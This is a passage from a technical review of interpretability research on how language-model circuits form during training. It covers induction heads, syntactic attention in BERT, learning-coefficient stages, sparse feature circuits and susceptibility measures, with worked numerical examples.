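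The timing is more precise in the small models, which have 200 checkpoints about 50 million tokens apart. The larger models have only 14 or 15, and the step count mostly doubles from one to the next. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so two changes in a large model could look simultaneous even if one came well before the other. In the small models, the phase change overlaps with the end of learning-rate warm-up, at 1.5 billion tokens. But the one-layer models had no phase change, so the schedule can't be the whole cause.

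### Which tokens gained and which lost

Olsson and colleagues recorded the loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, at every checkpoint. They treated each checkpoint as a point with 10,000 coordinates, whereas the clustering studies treat each token as a point whose coordinates are its losses at successive checkpoints. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the checkpoints vary most, and plotting them along the first two shows how a model's predictions changed during training.

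On this map, the paths of models with more than one layer turned sharply during the phase change. A turn alone would be weak evidence, since principal component analysis can produce sharp turns even from a random walk. These turns are stronger evidence because they came when the prefix-matching scores rose, and the one-layer model's path did not turn in that window.

Individual tokens are more informative. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, most changes in loss came where words repeated. The phrase "The Dursleys" takes four tokens, and the loss on the last, "leys", dropped because the same sequence had occurred earlier. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction circuit would explain both changes, but a general improvement in the model would explain only the drop.

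This is awkward for methods that group tokens by shared falls in loss. The same circuit moved the losses on "Leys" and "Potter" in opposite directions, so clustering by changes in loss would separate them. POLCA drops tokens whose projected loss rises overall, which could remove the tokens that most clearly distinguish copying from other kinds of progress.

One paragraph of text is only anecdotal evidence, so Olsson and colleagues also compared how the phase change altered token losses with how removing each head altered them. For example, the phase change might alter the losses on three tokens by −2, +1 and 0 nats, and removing a head afterwards might alter them by +1.8, −0.8 and +0.1. Projecting the second list onto the direction of the first gives −1.97; a complete reversal would give −2.24. A head whose removal adds 0.5 nats to every token's loss scores only −0.22. The measure therefore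 separates heads that produced this change from heads that are useful in general.

From these comparisons, they conclude that induction heads appear to cause the phase change in small models without MLP layers. But in the six-layer model, removing a head that formed in the second half of training had a similar effect, though it wasn't an induction head, and they could not explain why.

### Moving the phase change

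Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. Testing whether the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop requires changing how or when the circuit forms.

Olsson and colleagues did so with a small change to the architecture. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of two:

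new key<sub>j</sub> = σ(α) key<sub>j</sub> + (1 − σ(α)) key<sub>j−1</sub>

where each head learns its own α. If σ(α) is 0.3, the key at the position of B is 30% B and 70% A, so a head searching for A can land on B without help from an earlier layer. If induction drives in-context learning, a one-layer model should now develop it, and a two-layer model should develop it sooner. Both things happened.

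This also counts against the rival explanation that the phase change is when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, with induction as only one result, because a one-layer model cannot combine heads across layers. But the experiment covered only models with one or two layers, and a large model may form other useful combinations of heads during the phase change.

They also removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times across models and checkpoints. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the measured amount of in-context learning, which is possible because the score is the gap between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 nats on the 50th token and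 0.2 on the 500th, the model is worse at both, but the gap grows by 0.1.

In models with MLP layers the picture is less clear, because removing a head also disrupts whatever the MLP layers do with its output. In one of these models, removing a particular induction head had the opposite of the usual effect. Olsson and colleagues ran no such tests on their larger models, and their own ratings of the evidence reflect this:

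| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | They account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, without MLP layers | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also describes heads in large models that copy random sequences but perform more abstract tasks too. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model helped with translation. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape", each labeled with a number for its category, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. These examples make a broad role for induction heads plausible, but they don't measure how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from those heads.

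### Syntactic attention and grammar

The second case comes from BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical links, such as those from a verb to its object or a noun to its adjective. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this syntactic attention structure. (This is not the Chen team that clustered the LEGO puzzles.) The structure is a pattern of attention rather than a fully worked-out circuit, but they can still score it at the component level. They read a parse of each sentence from the heads' attention and count how many words it links to the correct grammatical parent.

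BERT's average loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps in each run. At the start of this drop, the parsing score jumped and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and a little later the model began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Chen and colleagues date both improvements with the same formula that Kangaslahti and colleagues later used for breakthroughs. Because both scores rise, the formula finds the start of each improvement here.

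The order suggests that the attention pattern made the grammatical ability possible. To test this, they added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, with GLUE standing for a set of language-understanding tasks:

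| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither the jump in parsing nor the later jump in grammar clearly appeared. A worse model alone doesn't explain the lower BLiMP score, because encouraging syntactic attention raised the loss even more and left BLiMP unchanged. But Chen and colleagues' claim that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong if it means all grammatical ability. Guessing scores 0.5 on BLiMP, so suppression removed 0.07 of the ordinary model's 0.24 gain over chance, or about 29%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to handle some of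 the grammar.

The penalty on attention between grammatically linked words also discourages attention to nearby words in general, because linked words are often close together. Chen and colleagues suggest that it pushes the model towards treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Penalising attention to equally close words with no grammatical link would help to separate the two effects.

Among finished models trained from different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were not better at language modelling. A researcher who looked only at finished models might therefore have dismissed syntactic attention as unimportant, even though blocking it during training harms the model.

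Suppressing syntactic attention also revealed a competing strategy, marked by a sudden fall in loss at around step 6,000, earlier than the drop in ordinary training. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower final loss than ordinary training, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model learning some of the competing strategy first. However, they chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss, and the advantage faded in longer runs. Ending the suppression during the competing strategy's transition produced the worst models. Ending it later did less damage, but the usual jump in syntactic attention no longer occurred.

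### Stages before the copying

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked at what comes before the induction circuit. They trained a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no MLP layers, much like Olsson and colleagues' small models, and divided its training into five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
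| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns bigrams, or which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and starts to use information about position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

Hoogland and colleagues found the stages by tracking the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can vary near their current values without raising the loss. Around a minimum, the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup> as ε gets smaller, where λ is the coefficient. With a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*<sup>2</sup>, that volume is a line of length 2ε<sup>1/2</sup>, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of *w*<sup>4</sup>, λ is 1/4, and a weight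 that has no effect adds nothing to λ. The coefficient is therefore a little like a count of the weights the model is using. It can change direction while the loss falls smoothly, because two networks with the same loss can depend on their weights in different ways. To estimate it at each checkpoint, they made small random changes to the weights, favouring those that kept the loss low, and measured how much the loss rose on average. They placed the boundaries between stages at brief plateaus in the resulting curve.

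The coefficient has a precise meaning only at a minimum, which a network in the middle of training hasn't reached. In practice, though, the estimates were stable, and other seeds gave similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues looked for measurements that shifted during each stage to find out what had changed. Most measurements shift at some point in training, so some of the matches could be coincidental. The coefficient fell during LM3, and they don't know why. Despite the word "drives" in their title, they leave establishing a causal link to future work.

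The evidence for the induction stages is stronger because the relevant scores already existed. These scores show that the previous-token heads strengthened first and that the whole circuit took about 10,000 of the 50,000 steps to form. The previous-token heads may have been useful before the rest of the circuit existed, because knowing the previous token also helps a model predict common three-token sequences. That would weaken the common explanation that the phase change is sudden because neither head is useful without the other. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) later studied the same model using a measure called susceptibility, and found that tokens completing a repeated pair separated from other tokens during LM3 and LM4.

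Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer on linear regression problems, with worked examples in its input. Late in training, the coefficient fell for a long time. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, a decline that the average loss on typical inputs would not show.

### From a coincidence in time to a circuit

In their small models, Olsson and colleagues had three kinds of evidence that linked the fall in token losses to a circuit. They had a prediction of which tokens should improve and which should get worse, a score for each head at the same checkpoints, and interventions that moved or removed the effect. The other two studies had some of these:

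| Study | Predicted change in behaviour | Score for components | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Better on repeated sequences, worse where a repetition breaks off | Prefix matching | Smeared keys during training, removal of heads afterwards |
| Chen and colleagues | Better grammatical judgements | Agreement between attention and grammar | Penalty or reward during training |
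| Hoogland and colleagues | Better on bigrams, then longer sequences, then repeated text | Previous-token and prefix matching | Removal of positional information, but none that changed when the heads formed |

Token losses, head scores and interventions each cover gaps in the others. Loss could fall on the tokens the circuit should help because of some other mechanism that also copies. A head's score could rise at the same time as an ability because both depend on the learning rate or on an earlier change. An intervention could hurt an ability by damaging the model in general, so it matters that the damage is confined to the tokens the circuit should help.

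For their cluster of noun phrases in apposition, Kangaslahti and colleagues identify only a group of tokens and the point in training when their loss falls. To go further, a researcher would have to propose a mechanism that recognises apposition, work out which phrases it should misclassify, and check whether the loss on those phrases rises when the loss on the cluster falls. This test would narrow the search for components to score and remove.

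Interventions during training are possible beyond very small models. To study more abstract in-context learning separately from copying, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppresses copying throughout the training of models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. It does this by masking the loss on tokens that induction could predict.

### Revisions to the induction-head account

Recent work has revised the original account of both when the phase change happens and how important the heads are. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a simple equation using batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat within a text and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. In *On the Emergence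 of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied a minimal copying task with a modified transformer and found that the time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length. They proved that the weights in this setting can move in only 19 dimensions, and found that 3 of these account for the head's emergence.

The phase change may also combine events that are separate in larger models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares induction heads with attention sinks, a pattern in which heads direct much of their attention to the first token of a text. In two models with about a billion active parameters, trained on the web dataset DCLM, the induction circuit reached its final size at 20 to 23 billion tokens. The attention sinks were only half formed at 264 billion tokens in one model and 419 billion in the other. They appeared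 abruptly in the first model and gradually in the second, despite the shared training data. On the Pile, an older collection of text, the induction circuit formed after about 6 billion tokens. Part of this difference could come from batch size or context length rather than the text.

Tests on larger models support a causal role for induction heads, at least in continuing patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on artificial token sequences. With all their induction heads switched off, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did only somewhat better. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

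Removing a single head gives weaker results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models, each with a head that had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.87, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the top head significantly reduced copying in three of the models but had little or no significant effect in the GPT-2 family, perhaps because other heads do the same job. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did as much damage or more. The models with the highest scores were not reliably the best at using context, though a sample of eight could reveal only a strong relationship. A high prefix-matching score therefore identifies a head that can copy but doesn't show how much the model relies on it.

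*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) argues that a different kind of head drives in-context learning. These heads produce function vectors, the compact task representations that Liu and colleagues used to predict accuracy curves. The two kinds overlap, so removing induction heads can also remove function-vector heads. To separate their effects, the researchers removed the top heads of one kind only if they were not in the top 2% for the other. The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues may partly be about what to measure. The score Olsson and colleagues used averages over all the tokens at two positions in a text, so it combines literal repeats with anything else that a longer context makes easier to predict. Tracking losses on repeated tokens separately from those on answers to tasks demonstrated in the text would show whether the two abilities emerge together.

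## Tying groups of tokens to parts of the model

Olsson and colleagues knew what an induction head does, so they could predict which token losses should fall and score how much each head behaved like one. When an algorithm finds a cluster of tokens, researchers don't start with a description of the mechanism behind it. They have tried two ways of finding the components involved. One is to search for the parts of the model that cause its predictions on the cluster. The other is to measure how each token's loss changes when the weights of each attention head vary slightly.

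### Features as the parts of a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, took the first approach on the finished 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They made their clusters with variants of the gradient method of Michaud and colleagues. (Eric Michaud is an author of both papers.)

Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so Marks and colleagues built their circuits from features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a plural noun. To find features, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activity vector **x** as a sum of a few items from a long list:

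**x** = Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> **v**<sub>i</sub> + **b** + error

Here **v**<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, *f*<sub>i</sub> is how active the feature is on the current token, and **b** is a constant. The list of features is 64 times as long as the activity vector, but training penalises large activations, so most features are zero on any given token. On average, between 3 and 215 features were active at once, depending on the part of the model. On an interpretability scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave randomly chosen features an average of 53 and randomly chosen neurons an average of 33.

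The features do not capture between 1% and 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues keep this error in the circuit as a separate node, so part of each circuit may have no interpretation.

### Estimating a cause from a slope

The causal effect of a feature on a token is the change in the token's loss when the feature is set to zero:

effect = loss with *f*<sub>i</sub> = 0 − ordinary loss

Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature. A linear estimate needs only the slope of the loss with respect to each feature's activation, and one backward pass gives all the slopes at once:

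effect ≈ slope × (0 − *f*<sub>i</sub>)

If a feature has an activation of 2 and the slope is −0.3, removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6 nats.

The estimate can be far off when the model is confident. Suppose the right token has a probability of 95% and a feature adds 4 to its score. Removing the feature lowers the probability to 26% and raises the loss by 1.30 nats. But the slope of the loss with respect to the score is only −0.05 at 95%, so the estimate is 0.2 nats. Marks and colleagues therefore use a version that takes more computation and averages the slopes at ten activations between zero and the normal value. In this example it gives 1.44 nats.

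This problem matters for their clusters, which contain only tokens the model predicts confidently. They checked both estimates against exact effects on 30 sentences and found them mostly accurate, except for the simple version in early layers. However, the check measured the difference between the log probabilities of two verb forms. That difference depends only on the two forms' scores, so it doesn't flatten out at high confidence as the loss does. The check is therefore weak evidence of the estimates' accuracy on the clusters.

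To assemble a circuit, Marks and colleagues add up each feature's effects over the positions in a text, average over the tokens in the cluster, and keep the features whose average effect exceeds a threshold. They then estimate the effect of each connection by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the slopes that link it to the loss. Suppose the earlier feature has an activation of 2, each unit of it adds 0.5 to a later feature, and the slope of the loss with respect to the later feature is −0.3. Cutting the connection then raises the loss by about 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 nats. Connections whose effects exceed a second threshold become the edges of the circuit.

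### How much of the behaviour a circuit explains

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Their measure of faithfulness is

(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the model's average preference for one verb form over the other, in log probability. *M* is the whole model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit held at its average activity, and ∅ is the model with everything held at its average. If the preference is 3 in the whole model, 0.5 with everything averaged and 2 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 0.6.

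Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on held-out sentences, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500 of them. This comparison favors the features, because a single error node can carry an entire activity vector. Removing the error nodes from the main stream of activity between layers severely disrupted the model. The scores were also calculated with the first two layers left intact, since features there tend to respond to specific words that may not recur in the test sentences. The circuit that Marks and colleagues describe in most detail has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

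They did not report faithfulness for the circuits of the automatically found clusters, and they call evaluating those circuits an important open problem.

### Two clusters with two mechanisms each

To make the clusters, Marks and colleagues selected tokens from the Pile with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3 nats, depending on the experiment. They left out any token that had followed the same preceding token earlier in the text, which excludes most simple copying. They tried several inputs for clustering, including the model's activity, the estimated effects of its features, and gradients. They used 100,000 tokens for gradients, ten times as many as Michaud and colleagues, and 8,192 for the other inputs. For gradients, they also replaced spectral clustering with k-means, after compressing each gradient to 30,000 numbers.

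The procedure produced circuits for thousands of clusters. The paper examines two of them closely:

- In cluster 382, the model continues a numbered sequence. Some features increase numbers and letters in general. Others recognise a specific number after a repeated word, as in "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter", and pass that number on to be increased.
- In cluster 475, the model predicts "to" before a verb. One set of features responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". Another responds to objects that can come between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to".

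Judging by their tokens, both clusters look like single skills, but Marks and colleagues found two mechanisms in each. Two clusters are too few to show how common this is, but they show that tokens with a coherent theme can depend on more than one circuit, even when they are grouped using the model's internals. If the two mechanisms in cluster 475 formed at different times, the cluster's average loss would fall twice, and a single date for the whole cluster would conflate the two events.

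### Dating a circuit

Marks and colleagues examined a finished model, so their circuits have no dates. The same steps could supply them if researchers repeated them at successive checkpoints:

1. Fix the group of tokens, and set some aside for testing.
2. At each checkpoint, describe the model's activity with features that keep their identity from one checkpoint to the next.
3. Estimate every feature's effect on the group's loss at each checkpoint, and assemble a circuit there.
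4. At each checkpoint, switch off all the features in the finished model's circuit together and measure how much the group's loss rises.
5. Date the circuit by the step at which that rise reaches half its final size.

Assembling a new circuit at every checkpoint helps avoid overlooking a circuit that mattered only earlier in training. If the group's loss fell before the final circuit affected it, an earlier circuit must have caused the drop. Switching the features off together matters because features that do the same job can compensate for each other, making each one's separate effect look small.

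The second step is the hardest. In their study of the readout, He and colleagues note that autoencoders trained from different seeds learn partly different features, so matching features between separately trained autoencoders is error-prone. They instead use a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for all the checkpoints and gives each feature its own direction at each checkpoint.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) combines crosscoders with estimates of causal effect. It compares pairs and triplets of checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. For one feature that detects the word ending "-ists", the effects at the three checkpoints made up 45%, 41% and 14% of the total. The feature mattered much less at the last checkpoint than at the first two, a change that would not be visible in a circuit from the finished model. But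 282 of the 286 billion tokens fall between the last two checkpoints, so the comparison can't show precisely when the decline happened.

Crosscoders also lose some information. Replacing the model's activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually raised the loss by less than 0.2, but it raised the loss by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. An error of that size could hide the effect of a weak feature.

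A circuit may not form at a single point in training. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and their contributions were roughly additive. Only the total changed sharply, so the curves for individual components may show no sudden change that matches a fall in loss.

### Susceptibility: how a head responds to a token

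The second approach starts with the heads and gives each token a number for every one of them. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this number a per-token susceptibility. For a head *C* and a token *y* after the text *x*, it is

χ = −Cov(φ<sub>C</sub>, ℓ<sub>xy</sub> − *L*)

where ℓ<sub>xy</sub> is the token's loss, *L* is the average loss, and φ<sub>C</sub> is the rise in average loss when only the head's weights change. The covariance runs over many small random changes to the weights. Take four such changes and three tokens:

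| Change to the head | Rise in average loss | Token A, loss relative to average | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Susceptibility | | −0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0 |

Changes that make the head work worse overall also make token A less likely, so the head seems to help predict A, which Baker and colleagues call expression. The same changes make token B more likely, so the head seems to lower B's probability, which they call suppression. Token C's loss is unrelated to how well the head works. In theory, the number also measures how φ<sub>C</sub> would change, on average, if *y* followed *x* slightly more often in the training data.

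Baker and colleagues sample the weights by taking many small steps from a checkpoint. Each step moves the weights slightly towards lower average loss, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. For each head, they ran four chains of 100 samples in which only that head's weights could move. Adam and colleagues use similar sampling to compare the losses on two examples, but in Baker and colleagues' method one of the two quantities compared belongs to a component.

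The formula Baker and colleagues use for their estimates isn't quite a covariance. It takes one of its averages from a separate set of samples in which all the weights vary. Expanding the formula gives

χ = −Cov<sub>head</sub>(φ<sub>C</sub>, ℓ<sub>xy</sub> − *L*) + mean(φ<sub>C</sub>) × (*A* − *B*)

where *A* is the average of ℓ<sub>xy</sub> − *L* when all the weights vary and *B* is its average when only the head's weights vary. *A* is the same for every head. A token whose loss is unusually sensitive to disturbance anywhere in the network could therefore get a large positive number for all the heads at once, whether or not any of them works against it.

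### The induction circuit among sixteen numbers

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each, so each token gets 16 susceptibilities, one per head. These depend on the token's context as well as the token itself. For one head, the susceptibility of "to" was mostly positive when it was an English word and mostly negative when it was inside a LaTeX command.

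Baker and colleagues measured 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text and ran principal component analysis separately for each layer. The first component was nearly uniform across heads and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was positive for word endings, repeated patterns and closing brackets, and negative for word beginnings and spaces. They take this as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. The shared term in the estimate could also explain this pattern, because a general disturbance should worsen predictions more for tokens that the model can predict from context than for the first token of a new word. Reporting the two terms separately would help to decide between these explanations.

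The second component is more informative, although it accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in one layer and 0.4% in the other. It separated the heads of the known induction circuit from all the others. In the first layer, the two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token had one sign, and the other five heads had the opposite sign. In the second layer, the component separated the two induction heads from the other six. Random signs would produce the correct split in a given layer less than 1% of the time. Baker and colleagues found the circuit in the same way in all four seeds they trained. The tokens at one end of the component were repeated patterns, and those at the other end were word endings.

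This is a good test of the method because earlier work had identified the heads by other means. It is less clear how a researcher would have interpreted the second component without that knowledge. The third component overlapped with heads known to match brackets, but less closely.

### Maps of a model in training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 260,000 tokens at four checkpoints during training. (This is not the Wang team that published the million loss trajectories.) They mapped the results with UMAP, an algorithm that links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points in two or three dimensions so that neighbours stay close. Each dot is a token in its context, and tokens lie close together when the 16 heads respond to them similarly. Colours mark eight kinds of token, including word beginnings, numbers and repeated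 patterns.

The maps show a long, thin body, which reflects the dominance of the first principal component. The main changes were:

| Step | What the map shows |
|---|---|
| 900 | A thin body with the colours mostly mixed |
| 9,000 | A group of spacing tokens separate from the body, and other colours still mixed |
| 17,500 | A thicker body, with repeated patterns on one side and word endings on the other |
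| 49,900 | Clear bands of colour, with the spacing tokens attached as a fin |

The thickening coincides with the formation of the induction circuit, and it can also be seen without the map. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variance among repeated-pattern tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The average susceptibilities of these tokens began to rise slowly around step 2,000 and then rapidly shortly before step 10,000, which dates the change more precisely than four maps can.

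The fin was a new finding. It contains spaces, tabs and line breaks that follow other spacing tokens, and tokens further out tend to follow longer runs. The longest run in the sample had 665 tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has a structure for counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they did not identify a mechanism or test the idea by intervening on the model.

Counting is one possible explanation, but an induction circuit could also continue a run of spaces. This work's definition of a repeated pattern excludes spaces and line breaks, so such copying would appear under the spacing colour. Position could also contribute, because a space that follows hundreds of others must come late in its text, and Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities tend to grow with the length of the preceding text.

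### Could the algorithm have drawn the fin?

UMAP can create shapes that aren't in the data. If each point has few neighbours, it may break a continuous spread into islands. It also distorts long distances and tends to even out differences in density. Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any shape that didn't appear throughout. They also varied how tightly the points could pack. These checks make it unlikely that one setting created the fin, but they would not reveal a bias common to all settings. Shuffling each head's numbers among the tokens and redrawing the map would show which shapes appear even when the heads are unrelated.

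A plot of the first three principal components, which doesn't use UMAP, also shows the separation of repeated patterns. It doesn't show the fin, whose tokens form a dense clump instead. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fin depends on later components, which together account for only 1.6% of the variance. The fin could still be real, since the induction circuit also appeared in a small component. The better evidence for it is that the heads' average susceptibilities change with the number of preceding spaces, a result that doesn't depend on any map.

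The final arrangement was more reproducible across the four seeds than the way it developed. All four runs ended training with a similar body and a fin, but the spacing tokens broke away from the body and later rejoined it in only two runs.

### Clusters without a map

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) identified groups of tokens computationally rather than by looking at a plot. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and subtracted each token's average across heads, which removes the uniform pattern. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for sets with low conductance, the share of a set's link ends that belong to links leaving the set. A set with 1,000 link ends, 100 of them on links that leave it, has a conductance of 0.1.

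They found 510 clusters that they consider interpretable, such as words that introduce a logical conclusion and left brackets in mathematical functions. Half of the clusters matched features from autoencoders trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia. Since those features come from a different model, a match shows that the two methods pick out the same kind of text, but not that they found the same mechanism. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

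In seven of the twelve examples that Gordon and colleagues highlight, every member of the group has the same output token. Michaud and colleagues had the same difficulty with gradients. The theory behind the clusters also starts from the data, predicting that two tokens will have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons in the text, provided that the model is sensitive to the pattern. A cluster is therefore good evidence that the model responds to a pattern, but the model could still use two mechanisms for that pattern, as it did with "to".

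Cost may limit how often researchers can repeat these measurements. Baker and colleagues estimate that measuring susceptibilities for all the heads costs about $2,000 per checkpoint for the 410-million-parameter Pythia and $5,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter version. At that rate, measuring twenty checkpoints of the larger model would cost about $100,000.

### Cause and response

Feature effects and susceptibilities both attach a number to a component and a token, but the numbers answer different questions:

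| | Feature effect | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One feature's activation, set to zero | A head's weights, by many small random amounts |
| What researchers measure | The change in the token's loss | Whether the token's loss rises and falls with the average loss |
| What a large value suggests | The model uses the feature for this prediction | The token depends on the head's weights in much the same way as the head's other work does, or in the opposite way |

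Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with the effects of switching heads off, using two heads and two kinds of text, and found a negligible correlation. They present this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. That may be true, but it also means that a susceptibility can't replace a causal test.

The mathematics suggests one reason for the mismatch. Suppose the checkpoint is at a minimum of the average loss, as the theory assumes, and the random changes to the head's weights are small and symmetric, with covariance matrix Σ. The covariance in the definition is then approximately

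½ tr(*H*Σ(*H*<sub>xy</sub> − *H*)Σ)

where *H* and *H*<sub>xy</sub> are the Hessians of the average loss and the token's loss for the head's weights, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The token's slope has dropped out, and what remains is whether its loss curves in the same directions as the average loss. Switching a head off is a large change, and its effect depends on the slope as well. In the middle of training the average loss isn't at a minimum, so slopes enter the susceptibility too, and its meaning may shift from one checkpoint to the next.

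Susceptibilities can still help date when a skill emerges. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) tracks how a model learning to predict moving particles responds to data with more collisions. When only the attention heads' weights varied, the susceptibility was positive early in training, then quickly turned negative just as the loss on colliding particles improved. When all the weights varied, it stayed flat, so the whole-model measurement missed the change. The paper concludes that the heads contribute to the new ability, though the matching timing is weaker evidence for this than an experiment that removed the heads would be.

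### Switching the circuit off

The cheapest test of whether a proposed circuit serves its group is to ablate it, which means switching it off, and compare the rise in loss on the group with the rise on similar tokens outside it. Suppose the results are:

| What is switched off | Rise in loss on the group | Rise on matched tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed circuit | 1.8 nats | 0.4 nats | 1.4 nats |
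| Random features, equally active | 0.3 nats | 0.3 nats | 0 |

The first row shows that the damage is mostly confined to the group, and the second shows that removing random features doesn't have this effect. With 200 tokens in each token set and 20 random feature sets, the test takes 22 runs per token, or 8,800 runs, which requires little compute for a small model. The group's tokens should be ones that weren't used to find the circuit.

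Matching control tokens on initial loss is essential. If an ablation lowers the correct token's logit by 2, the loss rises by 0.06 nats when that token had a probability of 99%, but by 1.43 nats when it had a probability of 50%. Without matching, a researcher could easily mistake this difference for evidence of a specialised circuit. The controls should also have the same output token. For cluster 475, they could be places where the model predicts "to" as a preposition, as in "drove to Paris", with equal confidence. If the loss rose just as much on these controls, that would suggest the circuit merely promotes the word "to".

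The same test can show whether a group should be split. Marks and colleagues inferred from the features and their connections that cluster 475 combines two mechanisms. If the model depends on them separately, switching off the first should mainly hurt prediction in "They were excited to", and switching off the second should mainly hurt prediction in "They asked us to".

Marks and colleagues ran a related test on a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On balanced data, the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance, while its accuracy on profession rose from 62% to 89%. Removing features can damage one ability and spare another, at least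 when people can tell by looking at a feature which ability it serves.

A small rise in loss after ablating a circuit is harder to interpret than a large one, because other components may compensate for the missing circuit. A large rise can also be misleading if the ablation puts the model in a state it doesn't normally enter. Setting the components to their average activations instead of zero reduces that risk.

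To test whether the spacing fin reflects copying or counting, a researcher could switch off the induction heads and compare how much the loss rises on spaces late in a long run and on equally predictable spaces that follow words. If it rose mainly in the long runs, copying would explain the fin better than counting. If it didn't, the next heads to test would be those whose susceptibilities change most with the length of the run.

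## When the loss changes later than the internals

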